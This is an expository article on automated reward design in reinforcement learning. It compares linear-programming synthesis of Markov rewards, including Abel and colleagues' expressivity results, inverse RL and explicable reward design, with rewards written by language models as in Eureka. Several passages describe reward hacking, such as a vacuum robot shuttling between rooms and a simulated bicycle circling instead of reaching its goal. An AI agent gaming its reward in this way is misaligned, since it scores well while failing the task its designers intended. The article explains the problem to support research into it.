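# Reward code written by language models compared with reward synthesis by linear programming

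## What a reward function is and two ways to produce one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The agent learns what the designer wants only through these numbers, so a badly chosen reward function produces an agent that does the wrong thing, often with considerable skill.

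People have mostly written reward functions by hand. There are two quite different ways to automate this. One starts from an explicit statement of which behaviours are acceptable in a small, fully known environment. A solver for linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) then returns a reward that satisfies the statement, or reports that none exists. In the other, a language model writes the reward as a program from a description of the task, then revises it using the results of training.

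### States, actions and value

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to return to its charging dock. It can be in the bedroom, in the hall or at the dock, and the hall lies between the other two. It can drive towards the dock or away from it, but if it drives away while in the bedroom, it hits the wall and stays there. Every move succeeds in this example. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, the transition probabilities would include that chance. The reward is 1 for the move that reaches the dock, where the run ends, and 0 for every other move.

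A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent earns from the start state, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. If γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in the bedroom, driving straight to the dock has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Passing through one more room on the way would lower the value to 0.81, because later rewards are discounted more. A policy that never reaches the dock has value 0.

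The vacuum cleaner's reward is a Markov reward function, which means it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward of 1 for reaching the dock only after cleaning the kitchen would not be Markov in this model, because the state does not record whether the kitchen has been cleaned. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function.

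### Defining the task and guiding the learner

A reward function can define a task, and it can also provide the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently, a distinction Abel and colleagues take from earlier work. The same function can do one of these well and the other badly.

The vacuum cleaner's reward defines its task perfectly but guides learning poorly, because every policy looks equally bad until the robot has reached the dock once. In a two-room flat, the robot reaches it by chance within seconds, but a five-fingered robot hand that earns a reward of 1 only for a successful pen spin might never succeed that way. Rewards like these, which are zero almost everywhere, are called sparse. A dense reward gives the agent some signal at most steps. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make learning faster.

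A reward function is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every move towards the dock and nothing for moves away from it. A robot that drives home now earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, and the run ends. A robot that shuttles between bedroom and hall forever earns 0.5 on every other move, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the optimal policy is never to charge.

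This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward under the written reward function while doing badly at the intended task. In the classic case, which has the same structure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Circling did earn reward, so the learning algorithm had not failed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a formal treatment from 2022, concludes that a stand-in for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise.

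Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to every transition from s to s′ the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state of higher potential then earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of about the same size. The theorem is that a policy is optimal under the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal under the original one. The optimal action-value Q\*(s, a) is the return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies a recursive equation, the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Since Φ(s) does not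 depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. The shaped value of any policy is likewise its original value minus Φ(s), so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

For the vacuum cleaner, let Φ be −1 in the bedroom, −0.5 in the hall and 0 at the dock. These are the values from the bedroom under all three rewards:

| Policy | Sparse reward | Plus 0.5 per move towards the dock | Plus the potential-based term |
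|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the dock | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Shuttle between bedroom and hall | 0 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| Stay in the bedroom | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The potential-based term raises every policy's value by exactly 1, which is −Φ(bedroom), so the order cannot change.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the MDP, only additions of this form and rescaling of the whole reward are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The linear-programming method is given the whole MDP, so it has more freedom in how it changes the reward.

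The theorem does not establish whether shaping helps. The ideal potential is the optimal value function because, as Klassen points out, the values left to learn are then zero everywhere, but anyone who has that function has already solved the task. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the rewards already present, and that shifting the potential by a constant can improve this benefit.

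### The reward design problem

The reward that states a task and the reward that teaches it best may differ, so a designer needs a way to compare candidates. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed judging a reward function by how well an agent that learns from it scores on a separate measure, which they called fitness. The best reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness, regardless of what it rewards.

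Their main illustration is a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step after a drink. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.05 per step when it was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it rewarded drinking, which fitness ignores. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst in this way. The margin for error was narrow, though. The best thirst penalty was about 0.04, and some functions rewarded quenched thirst so heavily that the agent hardly ate.

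Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, the paper that introduced the best-known system for having a language model write rewards, state the reward design problem as a tuple, which they take from a 2010 follow-up by Singh and co-authors:

P = ⟨M, 𝓡, 𝒜, F⟩

M is the world model, which consists of the states, actions and transitions of an MDP without the reward. 𝓡 is the space of candidate reward functions. 𝒜 is a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and F is the fitness function that scores that policy. The problem is to find the R in 𝓡 that maximizes F(𝒜(R)). Here F scores only the returned policy, whereas the 2009 version scored the agent's entire lifetime, including early learning, and averaged over a range of environments.

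The definition of a good reward includes the learning algorithm because a reward function that works for one learner may fail for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) give evidence of this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Using a version of the food-and-water grid with 200-step episodes, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how much an agent ate while learning from each. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. One reward function led to an average score of 232,055 with one standard deep-learning method and 107 with another.

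### Why people want to automate it

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined it by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite this figure to motivate Eureka, and add that 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. The 89% does not appear in the original survey. In the closest question, respondents were asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and four of the 24 said no, so at most 83% had. Respondents could tick several answers, and 31 of the 35 ticks (89%) were some version of yes, which is probably where the number comes from. The question was also about behaviour seen while developing the reward, not about the final reward. Seven respondents had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

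Twenty-four people is a small sample, and the same paper has a better argument for automation. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to get an agent to eat as much as possible in the food-and-water grid. They only had to set four numbers for the reward, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Sixteen of the 30 submitted numbers that encoded the wrong task for at least some placements of the food and water. Nearly all of them shaped the reward, although every algorithm available to them could learn from the sparse one.

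The most common cause, found in 83% of participants, was ranking the four conditions from worst to best and assigning numbers to match, without considering how the numbers add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being thirsty. The optimal policy was then to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, the same kind of failure as the circling bicycle. Computing discounted sums exactly with a solver rules out this mistake if the constraints are right, but a language model has no such safeguard, and much of the reward code it learned from was written by people with the same habit.

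### How the two routes fill in the tuple

The solver and the language model both address the reward design problem, but they put very different things in its four places.

| | Constraints and a solver | Task description and a language model |
|---|---|---|
| World model | All states, actions and transition probabilities of a finite MDP | The simulator's source code, or a list of its variables |
| Space of rewards | A number for each state, action or transition | Any executable program over the environment's variables |
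| Learning algorithm | An ideal learner that finds the optimal policy | A specific algorithm that trains on each candidate |
| Fitness function | Conditions on the values of policies, which hold or do not | A score for the trained policy, such as its success rate |

To produce a reward function by linear programming, the designer writes conditions such as "driving straight to the dock has a higher value than every other policy". The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so these conditions are linear in the rewards, and a linear program can determine whether any reward function meets them without training an agent. This requires someone to know every transition probability and specify which policies are acceptable.

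Ma and colleagues' system needs much less input. It takes a task description of about a sentence and the part of the environment's code that defines its variables. The language model writes reward code, a standard algorithm trains a policy on it, and the fitness function F scores the policy. The search has no access to F beyond these scores. It returns the best candidate it tried, though better ones may exist that it never sampled.

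Using a language model doesn't free people from having to say what they want, either. In the Eureka experiments, the people who wrote the benchmark tasks had also written the fitness functions, and these same functions served as the sparse-reward baseline. The task was therefore already defined, and the language model had to find a denser reward that would lead an agent to learn it. Abel and colleagues instead ask whether a reward can express the task at all, and they explicitly defer the question of how fast an agent would learn from it.

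## Linear programming from a set of acceptable policies

The main work on the constraint-based route is a 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues, which describes reward design with two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximizes whatever reward he receives. Alice first defines the task by stating which behaviours she prefers, without mentioning reward. She then uses a linear program to find a reward function that gets Bob to perform the task.

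### Three ways to state a task

Identifying a task with its optimal policy, as is common, leaves out how other policies compare. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The grid is four cells wide and three high, with one wall cell, one fire cell and one goal cell, and a run ends at the fire or the goal. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing in the start cell forever.

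*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proposes three kinds of task that can express preferences over behavior. A set of acceptable policies, or SOAP, is a non-empty set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The policies in the set are good and all others are bad. A policy ordering can have more than two grades and can leave some policies unranked. A trajectory ordering ranks sequences of N states and actions, so it can express a preference for reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty.

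A reward function realizes a task if the numbers it produces meet the task's constraints. In this table, V is the value from the start state:

| Task | What Alice supplies | What the reward must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP, equal version | The good policies | V(g) = V(g′) > V(b) for all good g, g′ and every bad b |
| SOAP, range version | The good policies | V(g) > V(b) for every good g and every bad b |
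| Policy ordering | Pairs of policies marked <, > or = | The values of each pair stand in the same relation |
| Trajectory ordering | Pairs of N-step trajectories marked <, > or = | The discounted returns of each pair stand in the same relation |

The equal version makes every good policy optimal, while the range version lets good policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad policy.

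A small environment shows the difference. It has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Every action leads to the other state, so the agent alternates between s₀ and s₁ forever. Let π₁₂ be the policy that takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and name the other three in the same way. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, the values are:

| Policy | Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Value |
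|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | a₁ | a₁ | 10.00 |
| π₁₂ | a₁ | a₂ | 5.26 |
| π₂₁ | a₂ | a₁ | 4.74 |
| π₂₂ | a₂ | a₂ | 0 |

Suppose Alice accepts every policy except π₂₂. Some reward realizes her task in the range version, but none does in the equal version, which requires all accepted policies to have the same value. Since π₁₁ and π₁₂ differ only in s₁, their values can be equal only if both actions give the same reward there. Comparing π₁₁ with π₂₁ gives the same result for s₀. All four policies, including π₂₂, would then have the same value.

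### From policies to a linear program

In the weighted sum of rewards that makes up a policy's value, the weights are the policy's discounted visits to each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

For π₁₂ in the two-state environment, the weight of (s₀, a₁) is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or 5.26. The weight of (s₁, a₂) is 0.9 times that, or 4.74, and the other two weights are 0. If R lists the rewards in the same order, the policy's value is the dot product ρ · R. The weights depend only on the policy, the transition probabilities and γ, so the algorithm can compute them before it has any rewards.

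For the equal version of a SOAP, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Collect the fringe, which consists of every bad policy that differs from some good policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the visitation vector ρ of every good policy and every fringe policy.
3. Pick one good policy g₀ as a reference and require ρ(g) · R = ρ(g₀) · R for every other good policy g.
4. Require ρ(f) · R + ε ≤ ρ(g₀) · R for every fringe policy f.
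5. Find the R and ε that satisfy these constraints with the largest possible ε. If this ε is positive, return R. Otherwise report that no reward function exists.

The range version drops the equalities in step 3 and repeats step 4 for every pair of a good policy and a fringe policy. Later methods use linear programs that start from a single demonstrated policy or an existing reward function.

Abel and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't limit the size of the rewards. Without a limit, the margin ε has no maximum if any reward works, because doubling every reward doubles every value and therefore ε. Requiring every entry of R to lie between −1 and 1 solves this. The limit doesn't rule out any task, because dividing a working reward by its largest absolute entry brings it within the limit and keeps ε positive. A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies the constraints with ε = 0, so the program always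 has a solution, and the task is expressible exactly when the largest ε is positive.

If Alice accepts only π₁₁ in the two-state environment, the fringe is π₁₂ and π₂₁. The difference in value between π₁₁ and π₁₂ is 4.74 times the difference between the two rewards in s₁. The rewards differ by at most 2, so ε cannot exceed 9.47. A reward of 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ reaches this maximum. The values of π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are then 10, 0.53 and −0.53. π₂₂ has the lowest value, −10, even though the program does not constrain it.

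### Why the fringe is enough

With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. If only one is good, the direct approach compares it with the other 80. The fringe contains only 8 policies, since a policy can deviate in any of four states by taking either of two other actions. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million policies, and the fringe of one good policy contains 30 of them.

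In general, each good policy adds at most |S|(|A| − 1) fringe policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof in the appendix by Abel, Dabney and colleagues limits the whole fringe to |A| times the number of good policies. That bound omits the number of states and would allow only three policies in the example above. The corrected bound is still polynomial, so the theorem still holds.

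The argument for ignoring all other bad policies uses the policy improvement theorem. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state raises its value in at least one state and lowers it in none. Repeating such changes leads from any policy to an optimal one, and the start-state value never falls along the way.

Suppose the linear program has found a reward that gives every good policy a higher start-state value than every fringe policy. A good policy can then be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. The sequence could leave the set of good policies only through a fringe policy, which would lower the start-state value, and improvements never lower it. The sequence therefore ends at an optimal policy inside the set. No policy outside the set can also be optimal. If one were, switching from the inside policy to the outside one, state by state, would pass through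 a fringe policy. That fringe policy would also be optimal, because any combination of the actions of two optimal policies is optimal, but this contradicts its lower start-state value.

Improving any bad policy in the same way produces a sequence that ends at an optimal policy, so the sequence must enter the good set at some point. The last policy before that point is one change away from a good policy, so it is on the fringe. It is worse than every good policy and at least as good as the original bad policy, so the original is also worse than every good policy.

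The algorithm is also correct when it reports that no reward realizes the task. The fringe constraints are some of the constraints that define the task, so if no reward satisfies them, none can realize the task.

The same reasoning gives a quick test for impossible tasks. If a reward realizes a SOAP, any good policy can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also good. If Alice accepts just two policies and they differ in two or more states, her task fails this test, so no reward can realize it in any environment.

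### An impossible task

Suppose Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state of the two-state environment. The good policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁. Write R₀₁ for the reward for a₁ in s₀, R₁₂ for the reward for a₂ in s₁, and so on. The agent is in s₀ on even steps and in s₁ on odd steps, so the values are

V(π₁₂) = (R₀₁ + γR₁₂) / (1 − γ²) and V(π₂₁) = (R₀₂ + γR₁₁) / (1 − γ²)

for the good policies, and

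V(π₁₁) = (R₀₁ + γR₁₁) / (1 − γ²) and V(π₂₂) = (R₀₂ + γR₁₂) / (1 − γ²)

for the bad ones. Each pair uses the same four rewards with the same weights, so

V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂).

If both good policies beat both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, but the two sides are equal. No reward function can therefore realize this task in either version. Any reward function that makes both good policies optimal also makes the bad ones optimal. The values in the earlier table satisfy the same equality, since 5.26 + 4.74 = 10 + 0.

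Abel and colleagues use this example to prove Theorem 4.1, which states that for each of the three task types there is a pair of environment and task that no Markov reward function realizes. Changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't make the task realizable, as the single-change test also implies. In a more natural example, Bob may choose any direction in a grid as long as he always moves the same way. The four good policies prescribe different actions in every cell, so no Markov reward makes them better than all others.

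A task can also be inexpressible because of states Bob never reaches. If Alice accepts one policy but rejects another that differs from it only in such a state, the two have identical visitation vectors, so no reward can separate them. Alice can fix this by accepting both.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as holding for every finite environment, which is slightly too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept either action or both, and simple rewards express all three tasks. The restatement is correct for environments with at least two states and two actions, because two policies that differ in two states always form an impossible SOAP.

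This is consistent with *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which points out that reward can express any single deterministic policy. A reward of +1 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other makes that policy the only optimal one, apart from differences in states it never reaches. Reward can fail to express what Alice wants when she accepts several policies or cares about the order of the rest.

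Skalse and Abate (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the order of the policies outside the acceptable set matters in practice. In a complex environment such as a robotics problem, training usually doesn't find the optimal policy, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. A set of acceptable policies (SOAP) with one member would leave those imperfect policies in an arbitrary order.

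### What the algorithm guarantees and what it costs

For any finite environment and any task of the three types, an algorithm can, in polynomial time, decide whether a realizing reward function exists (Corollary 4.4) and find one if it does (Theorem 4.3). For policy orderings, the program has one constraint for each comparison Alice makes. Trajectory orderings are simpler because the discounted return of a fixed sequence of states and actions doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

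However, the running time is polynomial in the size of the input, which includes Alice's list. The textbook grid has nine cells where Bob chooses among four actions, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. If Alice has no preference about what he does in five of those cells, her SOAP must list 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. A complete policy ordering would have to rank all 262,144. Abel and colleagues give the running time of the linear program as the cube of the number of comparisons.

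The need for a fully known, finite environment also rules out most robotics tasks, unless someone first builds a small model of them.

The theorem requires rewards that can take infinitely many values. Alice might prefer a reward that is easier to read, such as one that is always 0 or 1, but the problem then becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for all cases. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a policy ordering. Each variable in the puzzle gets two end states, one for true and one for false. An action that leads to either with equal probability must have an expected reward between 0 and 1, exclusive, so exactly one of the two states has reward 1. A clause such as "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to the three matching states with equal probability. Its expected reward must be more than 0, so at least one of x, y and z is true. An algorithm that found the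 rewards quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. The example behind Theorem 4.7 has two environments with the same three states and two actions. From s₀, Bob moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In the first environment, a₁ then keeps him where he is and a₂ moves him to the other state. In the second, the two actions swap effects. Alice wants a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In the first environment, these actions bring Bob to s₁ and keep him there, so a reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ works. In the second, they bring him to s₂ and keep him there, so the two reward values have to be swapped.

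This example is weak because it allows the reward to depend only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of +1 for the two actions Alice wants and −1 for the two she doesn't works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for such rewards but do not prove it. If Alice can list the environments Bob might face, she can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which finds a common reward if there is one.

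### How often tasks are expressible, and what Bob learns

In their first experiment, Abel and colleagues measured how many random SOAPs a reward function can express. The standard environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and a random transition function. Each SOAP contained two good policies, except when they were varying that number. They sampled 200 SOAPs for each data point and ran the algorithm on each. In six series of tests, they varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of good policies and how much the good policies differed from one another.

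The expressible fraction was below 1 in nearly all settings. It was higher for the range version than for the equal version, and it fell as the SOAPs grew. The paper describes the fall in expressibility as the good policies became less alike as the most striking trend, but cautions that such trends may not hold in other environments.

The single-change test accounts for much of that trend. An environment with four states and three actions has 3,240 possible pairs of policies, and only 324 of them differ in a single state. At least 90% of two-policy SOAPs are therefore impossible, whatever the transitions are. But the policies a designer accepts probably have more in common than policies picked at random, so she can't use these fractions to estimate how likely her own task is to fail.

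The second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward the algorithm designs. It used the textbook grid, with a slip probability of 0.35. When the agent slips, it moves at right angles to the intended direction, to either side with equal probability. The SOAP contained two very cautious policies, which choose a safe action in the cells next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress.

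Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. One group learned from the designed reward and the other from the usual one, +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Results were averaged over 50 runs, each with 250 episodes of ten steps. After each episode, they measured how closely the agent's current policy matched the nearest policy in the SOAP, counting only the states the agent would visit. Agents with the designed reward soon matched a SOAP policy, whereas with the usual reward the match levelled off slightly below perfect.

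This confirms that agents learn the intended behavior from the designed reward, but the comparison with the usual reward is unfair. The score measures agreement with the SOAP, and only the designed reward was derived from the SOAP. The usual reward makes somewhat different policies optimal, and Abel and colleagues say that neither set is necessarily better. The SOAP also contains a lot of information about how to behave, which someone had to work out beforehand.

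The experiment also gives little reason to expect fast learning elsewhere. The algorithm maximizes the gap in start-state value between good and fringe policies, and its linear program has no term for how soon the agent receives a useful signal.

### Rewards that express more tasks

If the algorithm reports that no reward exists, the state description may be missing information the task needs, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. In the two-state environment, the missing information is Bob's last action. If Alice adds it to the state, she can give a reward of 1 whenever Bob's action differs from his previous one. With γ = 0.9, both good policies then have value 9 and both bad ones have value 0.

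Reward machines add this kind of memory systematically. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes them as finite-state machines that run alongside the environment. Events in the environment change the machine's state, and the reward depends on both the machine's state and what has just happened. The vacuum cleaner that should return to its dock only after cleaning the kitchen needs a machine with one state for "kitchen not yet clean" and another for "kitchen clean". The reward is then Markov in pairs of environment state and machine state, so standard learning methods still apply.

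A reward machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) lists extensions that can, including machines with counters, which can carry out any computation if they have two or more. Someone also has to write the machine, and recent work uses AI for this. *RM-VLM* (2026) generates reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language.

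Another option is to give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) does this for the impossible two-state task. Action a₁ gives rewards (0, 0) and a₂ gives (1, −1), and a policy is acceptable if its two values are at least 2 and −8, respectively. The discounted use of a₂ must therefore be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, it is 4.74 and 5.26 for the good policies, and 0 and 10 for the bad ones.

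Miura's result can be stated geometrically by treating each policy's visitation vector as a point. A single reward with a threshold can separate good policies from bad ones if and only if the convex hull of the good points (the smallest convex region containing them) does not overlap the convex hull of the bad points. In the two-state task, the hulls overlap because the midpoint between the good points is also the midpoint between the bad ones. Several rewards are enough if no bad point lies inside the hull of the good ones. This always holds for deterministic policies, provided no good policy has the same visits as a bad one. Miura guarantees only that one reward per bad policy is enough, which could mean 79 rewards for two good policies among 81, and gives no algorithm for finding them. The agent also has to satisfy several conditions instead of maximizing one number, which requires different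 learning methods.

Skalse and Abate find that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. For example, except in degenerate cases, a single reward cannot rank policies by whichever of their rewards comes out worst. It also cannot rank them by one reward and use a second only to break ties. The tie-breaking result depends on including policies that choose actions at random, of which there are infinitely many. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and a finite environment has finitely many of these. A large enough weight on the first reward then gives exactly the same ranking as tie-breaking, so a linear program could find a single reward for it.

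A similar problem arises with risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total reward, so that further gains count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation for all possible trajectories. The only transformations a second reward can reproduce are rescaling the total and adding a constant.

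Skalse and Abate's third class covers tasks about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but the same reward will not work in every environment. They count this as a failure because building the reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning. This is a smaller objection to the linear program, which already requires a full model of the environment.

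*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a single-number reward is not enough when an outcome is so bad that even the smallest probability of it outweighs any improvement elsewhere. With any finite penalty, some chance of the outcome would be small enough to be worth taking. The reward then needs two components, with the second deciding only between options that are equally safe. The paper also shows that optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike optimal policies in constrained MDPs, where the agent maximizes one reward subject to limits on others.

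*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general answer to which goals a Markov reward can express. It starts with preferences over histories of observations and actions, and over gambles on those histories. If these preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory, some reward function represents them, but it may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step and lies between 0 and 1. This factor serves as the discount, so the discount may vary from step to step.

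The impossible two-state task violates the fifth axiom. After a₁, Alice wants a₂ next, and after a₂ she wants a₁. The earlier step reverses her preference, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference.

Bowling and colleagues also object to defining goals as sets or rankings of policies, because a goal that specifies the right policy leaves the agent nothing to work out except how to execute it. This fairly describes the SOAP method, since Alice needs to know which policies are good before she can run the program. In the grid experiment, she had effectively solved the problem before Bob began. A trajectory ordering describes outcomes instead, so it leaves Bob more to work out.

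More expressive rewards usually make the agent's problem harder. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared every pair of 17 ways of stating objectives and found many pairs in which each can express something the other cannot. For example, temporal logic, which states conditions such as "eventually reach the dock", can express some policy orderings that reward machines cannot. But a formula is only true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies, whereas a Markov reward sometimes can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive options is practical to optimize in general.

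Abel and Ho say that some ways of stating goals can express more than a Markov reward, and they include programs that output rewards. Such a program can keep a counter or record which rooms the robot has cleaned. But if its output depends on an unlimited history, the value of a policy is no longer a weighted sum of finitely many unknown numbers, so the linear program above does not apply.

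## Optimised rewards that also make learning faster

If one reward expresses a task, many others do too, and an optimiser can choose among them. The SOAP algorithm picks the reward with the widest margin between good and bad policies. Other methods pick rewards that are simple, that speed up learning, or that still work when the agent is imperfect.

### A simple reward for a known policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this into a linear program for the case where the designer knows the whole policy π and the transition probabilities. They assign a reward R(s) to each state. If P_π holds the transition probabilities under π, the policy's values from all states are

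V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, its action leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If P_a holds the transition probabilities for taking action a everywhere, this means

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

A reward of 0 in every state satisfies this constraint, since every action then has a value of 0. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that any constant reward does too. Such rewards make every policy optimal, so an agent can learn nothing from them.

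Ng and Russell therefore add an objective. They maximize the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between π's action and the best alternative, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. They also cap each reward at a fixed size. The penalty favours rewards that are 0 in most states.

The vacuum cleaner shows what λ does. Let π drive towards the dock, let rewards lie between −1 and 1, and assume that the robot never leaves the dock once it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the sum of the gaps is 2.8R(dock) − 0.8R(hall) − 2R(bedroom), and the program returns these rewards:

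| λ | Bedroom | Hall | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ just below the point where the solution becomes 0, which gives the simplest reward, here the sparse one. Like the SOAP algorithm, the linear program doesn't account for learning speed.

The method is fast on small problems. Zhu and colleagues solved a 16 × 16 grid with five actions in 1.65 seconds. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the original in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the original policy optimal everywhere, the mismatches in the other 6% must come from ties or rounding. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the constraints hold strictly only if π is the unique optimal policy.

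*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) excludes the zero reward by requiring every gap to be at least 1, and minimises the sum of the absolute rewards. A version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lets some gaps fall below 1.

With rewards that depend only on the state, positive gaps are sometimes impossible. Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the only other room, and π always moves. Positive gaps in both rooms would require each room to be more valuable than the other. Only constant rewards make this policy optimal, and they make staying just as good. Every problem has a nonzero reward that makes the policy optimal, because any nonzero constant reward does, although Komanduru and Honorio also describe problems that have none.

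### Explicable reward design

A beginner can't act on a reward that lies many steps away, even if good policies far outperform bad ones in the long run. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), describes a method aimed at this problem called explicable reward design (ExpRD), which Devidze and three co-authors first published in 2021. In ExpRD, a teacher knows the full MDP, including an original reward that is nonzero only in goal states. The teacher computes the optimal policies and then designs a new reward for a learner.

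To keep the new reward from changing the task, the teacher selects one or more of the original optimal policies and requires them to remain optimal. In each state, the actions they choose must also be better than every originally suboptimal action by at least the smallest margin between the best action and a suboptimal one under the original reward. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward is then optimal under the original, but the converse may not hold, so this condition is weaker than the one potential-based shaping satisfies.

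The teacher can allow rewards in at most B states besides the goal states, which makes the reward easier for people to read and check. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, usually puts a reward in nearly every state. Devidze's intended uses include educational games, where the learner is human, and robot tasks with subgoals.

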